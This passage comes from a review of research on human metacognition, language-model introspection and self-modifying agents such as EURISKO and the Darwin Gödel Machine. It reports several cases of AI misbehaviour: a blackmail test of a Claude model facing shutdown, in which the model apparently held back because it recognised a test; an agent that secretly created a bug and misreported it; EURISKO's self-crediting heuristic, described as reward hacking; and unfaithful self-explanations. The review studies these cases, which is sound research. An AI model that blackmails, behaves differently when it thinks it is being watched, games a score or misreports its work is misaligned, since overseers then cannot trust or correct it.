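where $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If she guesses, $d'$ is 0. If $H$ is 81.5% and $F$ is 18.5%, $d'$ is about 1.79.

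She also rates her confidence after each answer. The number meta-$d'$ is the performance at which a person with ideal self-monitoring would produce ratings as informative as hers. If it is 1.23, her efficiency is

$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.23}{1.79} \approx 0.69.$$

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports an average $d'$ for one group that corresponds to answering correctly 81.5% of the time. The group's average meta-$d'$ implies that an ideal self-monitor who was right only about 73% of the time could have given equally informative confidence ratings. People in that experiment therefore knew a fair amount about which of their answers were right, but less than the evidence behind the answers would have allowed.

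Some of the shortfall may come from inconsistent use of the scale rather than poor self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau point out that the ratio also falls if someone calls the same feeling a 3 on one trial and a 2 on the next. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of metacognition and found none perfect. Most gave the same person rather different scores on different days, which makes it hard to tell whether training has improved anyone. A person can also know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing why.

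### Training people to know themselves better

Training self-knowledge is the most direct test of whether it can improve. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions and 2,160 trials, 29 of them received points for confidence that matched their accuracy, while the other 32 received points for their performance on the brightness task.

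The first group's confidence came to match their accuracy more closely, and this improvement in calibration carried over to a memory task they hadn't trained on. The type of training accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much people's calibration changed, but only about 11% of the variation in how much their metacognitive efficiency changed. The data were inconclusive on whether the gain in metacognitive efficiency carried over to memory.

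A calibration score can rise without any gain in self-knowledge. The scoring rule in this experiment was

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{accuracy} - p)^2,$$

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the confidence rating converted to a number from 0 to 1. A rating of 2 counts as 1/3 and a rating of 3 as 2/3. The experimenters kept adjusting the difficulty so that people were right about 75% of the time. Someone who always answered 2 would therefore score 0.64 on average, and someone who always answered 3 would score 0.81, although neither can tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Confidence did in fact jump in the first training session. Carpenter and colleagues ran simulations to check this point and found that a general rise in confidence would not explain the gain in efficiency.

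Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, suspected that the gain in efficiency had another cause. The first session had not rewarded good confidence ratings, and the meaning of the scale had changed after it. In a choice between two images, "very low confidence" naturally means a guess, which is right half the time, but the training rewarded people as if it meant they were certain they were wrong. Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that efficiency had risen between the first and second sessions, with no significant further gain from the training group's remaining sessions.

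They then repeated the training with both problems corrected and found no improvement. Their data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. But the new group had only 18 people, and the researchers compared it with the original experiment's control group instead of recruiting a new one.

Haddara and Rahnev tested a much larger group of 443 people and told about half of them after every trial whether they had judged a grid of letters correctly. This did not improve metacognitive sensitivity, and neither did a week of feedback over 3,500 trials in a second experiment. Feedback did help people choose a suitable general level of confidence. The correlation between people's performance and their average confidence was 0.27 with feedback and 0.006 without it. This benefit disappeared when the same people had to judge whether a grid contained more red or more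 blue circles. Haddara and Rahnev concluded that feedback helps people adjust their strategy but doesn't improve the underlying ability.

Training might still transfer under better conditions. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that metacognitive efficiency on different kinds of task draws partly on shared resources, so improving it on one kind could in principle help with another. So far, though, trials have not reliably improved metacognitive efficiency on the trained task.

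### From better self-knowledge to better thinking

Even if training makes people's confidence more accurate, it may not improve their thinking. In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people who received points for their performance learned to judge smaller differences in brightness. Those who received points for accurate confidence did not reliably do so, although the difference between the groups was too small to be conclusive. Monitoring oneself may even worsen performance. *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* found that people made more mistakes when they had to report their confidence.

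Having to explain one's reasoning can improve performance on a task. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons between people who spoke while working and people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud made no difference, but people who had to explain what they were doing did better than those who said nothing. They may have done better because they took more care, not because they had learned how their minds worked.

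Classroom programmes have had some success. *Training of Awareness in ADHD* describes one for eight- and nine-year-olds that improved reading comprehension and memory by 0.25 to 0.79 standard deviations compared with a control group. The programme involved only 31 children and combined lessons on monitoring their own thinking with many other activities, so the gain can't be credited to self-knowledge alone. The review *Metacognition* reports that most pooled analyses of training in related skills, such as working memory and self-control, found weak effects that didn't last. In children, training one skill improved that skill but not others.

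Training against particular biases has a better record. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students one training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some students trained before working on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and others trained afterwards. Nobody told them the case was related to the training. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the solution that the bias favours.

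The students changed how they made a decision, and the change carried over to a new setting. But they learned about a bias that people have in general and a way to guard against it. An outsider could teach both without knowing anything about the individual students, who didn't need to observe the bias in themselves.

A person can also know every detail of an error and still be unable to stop it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads and the other has tails. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal. The viewer can still trust the ruler, much as the students could learn to look for contrary evidence. In both cases, people use what they know to work around the process that misleads them, without changing it.

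Neurofeedback comes closer to changing the process. A machine measures brain activity and gives the person a signal, such as a circle that grows when the activity moves towards a target. In a 2016 experiment, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues used this method to raise and lower people's confidence without changing how well they performed. The participants didn't know what the researchers were training. They used search and selection, trying different mental activities and repeating whatever made the circle grow.

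Neurofeedback has been disappointing as a treatment. In *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2025), Westwood and colleagues pooled 38 randomised trials. In the trials where symptom raters probably didn't know who had received the training, the average benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from none. People can therefore learn to change a measured brain signal without getting the behaviour change they wanted.

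### What carries over to other minds

Human introspection never reveals the brain's mechanism. Even the most accurate participants in the rental experiments knew only that size had mattered more to them than the kitchen, not which neurons had weighed the two. The failures of introspection are therefore evidence against trusting untrained people's reports about their own minds, but they don't show how well a mind could inspect its own mechanisms, because no person has ever had a complete and readable record of her own brain.

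The training results are also hard to apply to a mind that can edit itself. If a person learns about a flaw in her thinking and doesn't improve, she may have misunderstood the flaw, or she may have understood it but had no way to change it. The second explanation is clearly right for the Müller-Lyer illusion. A mind with write access to its own mechanisms could change a flaw it understood, so human failures to benefit from self-knowledge probably make self-modification look harder than it would be for such a mind. Human successes are also a poor guide, because people mostly succeeded by adopting a rule or adjusting a strategy, which doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism.

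Psychologists also rarely have an independent record of the thought a person reports. Morris and colleagues had to infer people's weights from their choices, and Nisbett and Wilson had to infer causes from differences between groups. But an experimenter can place a particular state inside a language model and check whether the model reports it.

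## Experiments on whether language models can introspect

Language models can sometimes correctly report facts about themselves that nothing in their input reveals. But they often fail, and their correct reports are mostly about what they will answer or which concept is active inside them, not how they arrive at an answer.

Researchers have asked models to predict their own answers, to describe preferences they acquired in training, and to detect changes to their activations. These experiments have to rule out ordinary inference, because a model can often learn about itself the way an outsider would. Comșa and Shanahan, for example, asked Google's Gemini about its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They count a correct answer as introspection because the temperature affects the text and Gemini can judge it from the text. But anyone who reads the text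 can make the same judgment, so a correct answer does not meet Song and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an advantage over outsiders.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about replies they had not given. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the original prompt separately to check the prediction.

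At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. As a control, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had only learned from the examples, the second should have predicted the first model's behaviour about as well as the first did.

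| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More examples hardly improved GPT-4o's predictions of Llama, which levelled off at 35.2% accuracy.

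Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. It was therefore not just repeating what it had memorised about its earlier behaviour.

The researchers suspect that the model works out its reply internally and then reads off the property. This would explain why the ability fails for long replies, because a network does a limited amount of computation before each word and can't compose a whole film review before answering a question about it. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the mood of a review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

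The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?", a tendency closer to a motive. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that the second model in such experiments may be a poor comparison. Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently, so it may be hard to train GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior even if Llama has no special access to that behavior. A better comparison would be a model almost identical to the first, so they compared 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

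They tested grammar and word prediction, where a researcher can read the model's knowledge directly from the probabilities it gives to pieces of text. For a pair of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the model's preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model can introspect, these stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one model's stated preferences matched the other's probabilities, with no further gain when the two were the same model. All the models judged the sentences better than chance, so they had understood the questions.

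The two results are compatible. Binder's models could predict themselves only after training, which the models in the grammar study didn't receive. A model can also answer a grammar question from its general knowledge of English without using its own probabilities. The study is good evidence that privileged access doesn't come automatically with skill in language, but it leaves open whether training can create it. A decisive experiment would give Binder's training to a model and its near-twin and compare them.

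Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without special training on four tasks, called Introspect-Bench. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its reply. In another, it sees five wordings of a question and has to say which produced a given reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the other models were not near-twins of the models they predicted, so the objection to Binder's control applies here too.

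In one task from Naphade and colleagues, GPT-5.2 first decided an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its answers without reasoning came closer to that decision when the researchers asked it to predict what it would choose than when they simply asked it to choose. They offer a simpler explanation than foresight. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the request to predict spread the network's attention more widely over the text, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. A model could get closer to its considered decision that way without knowing anything about itself.

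### Describing trained preferences

A researcher can also train a disposition into a model and then ask the model to describe it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models then produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure", although they had never been trained to describe themselves.

In a similar experiment, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when choosing between options, then asked the models what those weights were. Unlike in the rental experiments on people, the researchers knew the true weights, because they had trained them into the models. The models reported the weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to decisions the models had not learned in the experiment.

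These experiments come closer than any others on models to showing self-knowledge about motives. A model learned a preference from examples and could then state it. But an outsider who read the insecure code could describe that preference just as well, so Betley's result does not demonstrate privileged access.

The model may not be examining its disposition. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights, is enough to produce this kind of self-description. Adding a single fixed pattern to the activations reproduces the whole effect on behaviour. If one pattern makes a model both write insecure code and talk about insecure code, its self-description will be correct without the model examining the cause. The patterns also differed from one subject to another, which is evidence against a general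 ability to read one's own dispositions.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models could detect activation patterns that he had added to them. For example, to get the pattern for "all caps", he recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracted those for a comparison text. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern to the model's activations while it answered in some trials, and added nothing in others. The prompt was the same in both cases, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether a pattern had been added.

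Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that the models often added details nobody could check, such as saying the thought felt too intense.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words. The model must also have registered the state before describing it. If researchers inject "love" and ask what the model is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with "love" because of the injection. It would be right without having recognized anything. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether there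 was an injected thought, since a push towards the word "love" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". He regards correct answers to this question as only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. Claude afterwards called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently uses its earlier activations to judge whether a word was intended, which an outside reader of the conversation can't do. But this access makes it easy to deceive, much like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen.

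Models also have some control over these states, though using it doesn't change their weights. When Lindsey asked Claude to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums became stronger than normal. It also became stronger when he told Claude not to think about them, but by less.

### False alarms and hidden ability

A model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports both rates for open models. Gemma 3 27B made no false alarms with the standard prompt, but it made some with two other prompts, including one that asked only whether it noticed anything unusual.

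The version of Gemma without assistant training could not tell whether there was an injection, and claimed to detect one in about 40% of trials either way. In another model, Macar and colleagues traced the ability to detect injections to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it.

Assistant training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the activation pattern behind refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Training one small set of added numbers raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The usual low scores therefore underestimate what these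 networks can report.

The same study found that the model uses largely different components to detect an injection and to name the injected concept. In detection, some components respond to many kinds of unusual change and suppress a second group, which would otherwise make the model answer "no". The components that name the concept are in later layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a similar conclusion from models' behaviour. Large open models could detect that something had happened even when they could not say what. Their wrong guesses were often common words for concrete things, such as "apple", and came sooner than the right ones. On this account, the model detects that something has happened without detecting the cause, then guesses a likely one.

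Researchers disagree about whether such an alarm is introspection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is, because it fits leading theories in philosophy and psychology. Singh and colleagues argue that it may only be a general reaction to anomalies, and they want evidence of a separate process that monitors the first. Whether or not it is introspection, such an alarm could help a mind detect tampering but would not identify which part to repair.

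In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that a model can't solve just by detecting that something is abnormal. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and only its first word counted. Guessing the position would be right 10% of the time. Three models averaged 54%, 44% and 66% correct. Injecting random patterns of the same size gave results below chance, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change.

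Zou and colleagues then traced these reports to specific attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group of heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change. One or two heads in a later layer help determine which position it names. When the researchers pointed those later heads at a different position, the models most often named that position, although the injection was somewhere else. The report depends on a real internal signal, but it can be wrong if the heads don't carry that signal correctly.

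The researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores come from favourable conditions. Some versions of the task also produced many false alarms. When the labels were digits in random order, the Llama model answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

A model shown an image might also mistake an injected concept for something it sees. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers show a model a plain grey image while injecting a concept into its answer. They score separately whether the model detects the injection, names the concept and claims to see it.

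### How much depends on the prompt

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injected pattern is still present while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the pattern before questioning the model, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model could rely only on traces that the injection had left in its stored record of the earlier conversation.

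When they asked whether there had been an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one, so the document did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general.

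The model could also identify some of the concepts from a list of nine. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. Perfect identification would give

$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The model's internal signals gave 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Under the most favourable prompt, they gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, "programming" was correct almost every time, while "cats" and "bread" were never correct.

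Other results make the effect of the document harder to interpret. In a larger Llama model, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. When the researchers asked the Qwen model a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed especially prominent, meaningless filler text helped more than the document did. Injections also made the model up to 25.8 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, this effect was larger than the effect on questions about the injection.

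The model also did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had changed its weights. It could sometimes tell that something had changed, but apparently not whether it was its weights or its activations. A mind that modifies itself would need to know the difference, because only a change to its weights would last.

In this experiment, a researcher reading the model's internal layers could detect injections even when the model answered "no", which is the opposite of privileged access. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted each layer's activations into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, but it fell sharply in the last few layers.

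### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activation patterns that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ at word $t$ of a text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ those in the last layer at the same word or a later one. The researchers calculated the average effect of the first on the second over 1,000 texts:

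$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The model contains a table $W_U$ that turns its final activations into scores for words. The product of the two tables, $W_U J_\ell$, has one pattern for each word in the vocabulary. When a word's pattern is active in layer $\ell$, the model becomes more likely to use that word, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text without making the model more likely to use it in general.

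At any moment, only about 25 of these patterns are active above chance. The researchers call the set of such small combinations the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, and it carries meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. The percentage measures the size of the activity rather than its importance, but it does mean that most of the network's activity lies outside the part that the model can readily put into words.

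To show that reports come from the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues changed its contents. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They then split the full activation pattern for each of many concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the pattern's variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

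The model also reasons with these patterns. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active contents of the J-space, Claude's success at such multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

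The model uses much of its knowledge without passing it through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some other part of the network still represented the correct language, even though Claude reported the wrong one.

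The finding closely parallels global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research but also list differences between Claude and humans. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of activity, whereas information passes through Claude's layers in one direction for each word. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the 25 active patterns probably amount to about six distinct ideas. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

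### Knowing a concept and knowing the mechanism

A model can report that "spider" is active without being able to report how it got from spiders to eight legs. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work on arithmetic, in which a model's account of how it added had little to do with how it got the answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

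An engineer who believed this account would look for a carrying step that did not exist. The error is especially informative because addition is short and simple, and the model's answer was right. The error resembles human confabulation, but to modify itself, a model would need to know its actual mechanism, not just a plausible method.

Models may also give incomplete accounts of their motives. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Apparently it had behaved well partly because it recognized a test. If Claude had attributed its restraint only to its principles, it would have left out one of the causes, and the researchers could have detected the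 omission because they had changed the activations.

In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made Claude begin its reply by choosing an option that it normally rejects. The word "BUT" became prominent in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option. The lens showed a sign of conflict that Claude did not mention in its reply. The researchers did not ask Claude about any conflict, so it may still have been able to report one.

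Tentative evidence also suggests that Claude monitors itself. When Gurnee and colleagues told it not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in its J-space in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the version without assistant training. They warn that the instruction may have caused this even if the model had not registered a failure.

These abilities are very far from exact knowledge of one's own reasoning and motives. In Binder's main experiment, the best self-predictions were right about half the time, for replies of about one word. In the injection experiments, the model reported a single concept that researchers had made unusually strong. None of these experiments asked a model which of its weights or components had produced an answer, or what would happen if someone changed them. Naphade and colleagues call that kind of introspection very limited even in large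 models, and leave testing it to others.

A model could learn more by using the Jacobian lens on itself, but this would be self-inspection. Developers with the same tools are not close to a complete understanding either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

### Whether better introspection improves performance

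None of these experiments shows that a model became better at solving problems because it had learned to introspect better. Plunkett and colleagues made models' reports more accurate, and Macar and colleagues raised the rate of detection, but these changes improved the reports themselves. Binder and colleagues looked for wider benefits. Their trained models improved on one closely related test, but not consistently on other tests of self-knowledge, and were not clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that self-prediction has no practical use in its present form, since anyone who wants to know how a model would answer can run it.

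The nearest thing to a positive case is a training method that Gurnee and colleagues call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted 10,000 partly finished tasks and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it to answer with reflections based on principles written by Anthropic, but did not train it directly on how to continue the task. They then tested it without interruptions.

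In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed 176 such patterns, the score rose to 0.22, so these patterns were responsible for most of the improvement.

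This is good evidence that teaching a model what to say about a situation can change how it acts there. But the training rewarded reflections that followed a set of principles, whether or not they accurately described the model's states. People also chose the principles and carried out the training. To test whether accurate self-knowledge helps, an experimenter could give one copy of a model a true account of its own weaknesses, give another copy an equally detailed account of a different model's weaknesses, and see which copy improves itself more.

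## AI agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that edits its own scaffold can open a file, find a fault and fix it without having to introspect. The language model that does the editing usually stays fixed. Such agents have made large gains on programming tests, but trial and error could explain many of these gains just as well as understanding could.

### EURISKO

Lenat's EURISKO grew out of AM, his earlier program, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to Lisp code. AM eventually stopped making discoveries, apparently because it could not invent new heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. EURISKO therefore treated heuristics as another subject to explore, and its rules could create and revise other rules.

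Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, reports that getting a program to improve its own heuristics was much harder than he had expected. Edits by his earlier program, AM, had worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one concept often produced another meaningful concept. The same kinds of edit almost always turned a good heuristic into a useless or harmful one. Lenat solved this by designing a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, such as its conditions and actions. Small changes then usually produced a rule that made sense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, concluded more generally that a representation's form has to match its meaning closely. In EURISKO, a person had to find the representation that made self-modification work.

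EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of ships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every concept had a "Worth" of up to 1,000, and the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 as EURISKO simulated battles. The first changes to the fleets were random. Later, the program derived new heuristics from each victory, for example that smaller ships were better. Its fleet won a tournament, and a new fleet won the next year, although the organisers had changed the rules a week beforehand.

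Each concept in EURISKO had a slot for its creator's name. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg recount that one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would make EURISKO use it more often. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls such rules parasitic because they took control of the criterion that was supposed to judge them. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

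EURISKO also had some success inspecting itself. It kept records of how long its functions took to run. Most rules had a quick test for relevance, followed by a slower and more careful one. If a new rule's quick test was actually the slower one, the program could detect the fault from these records and correct it. EURISKO also had full access to the code that controlled its own operation, but when it tried to change that code, Lenat writes, "this has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. EURISKO also needed people to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for each new field, which led Lenat to build Cyc.

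### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models have much of the programming skill that EURISKO lacked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to build a system that replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a crude editing tool that can only overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

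1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 test problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents try another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

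An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of problems it solved and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solved only 20% gets about 0.05, so the system still tries it occasionally. This was useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents.

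After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents could now view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose the best one. A programmer could read and judge all these changes.

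Some of the gains carried over to a different benchmark and a different model. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. With its model replaced by the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini, adapted less well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% compared with the starting agent's 35.6%.

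The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

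On SWE-bench, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 percentage points when its editor never improved. Letting the new agents do the editing added the other 11. The archive mattered more, since agents that edited themselves without one gained only three points. Without an archive, one bad edit could spoil every later version. The two contributions overlap, so they can't be added. Luck may also explain part of the differences, because a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and the researchers describe repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

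### Other ways to choose and make changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that programs better will also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues cast doubt on this by finding that a program's own score can be a poor guide to its potential. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). If one agent solves 45% of problems but its descendants average 42%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 55%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would rank the second higher.

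The skill of the underlying model also matters. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a short program asks a language model to improve pieces of code. When the researchers applied the program to its own code over repeated rounds, it got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that STOP also depends on outside tests to judge its changes.

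SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, changes a model's weights through ordinary training. The model writes its own study material, such as a list of facts that follow from a passage, and trains on it. The researchers then reward it for writing material that led to better answers. This too is search and selection, because the model can learn which material works without any understanding of how that material changes its weights.

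The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. This removes one obstacle to recursive self-improvement, but an editable procedure may still fail to improve.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

AI research is a harder test than fixing bugs, and more relevant to an intelligence explosion. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes AIDE², a two-agent system from the company Weco. The inner agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as one that trains a model to make predictions, within a fixed budget. It sees a public score while it works. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so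 far on a private score, computed on hidden data.

The outer agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, was a commercial research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The inner agent was a much simpler program running on Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the outer agent, which made the rewrites, stayed the same throughout the main run, so the system did not meet the stricter definition of Liu and colleagues.

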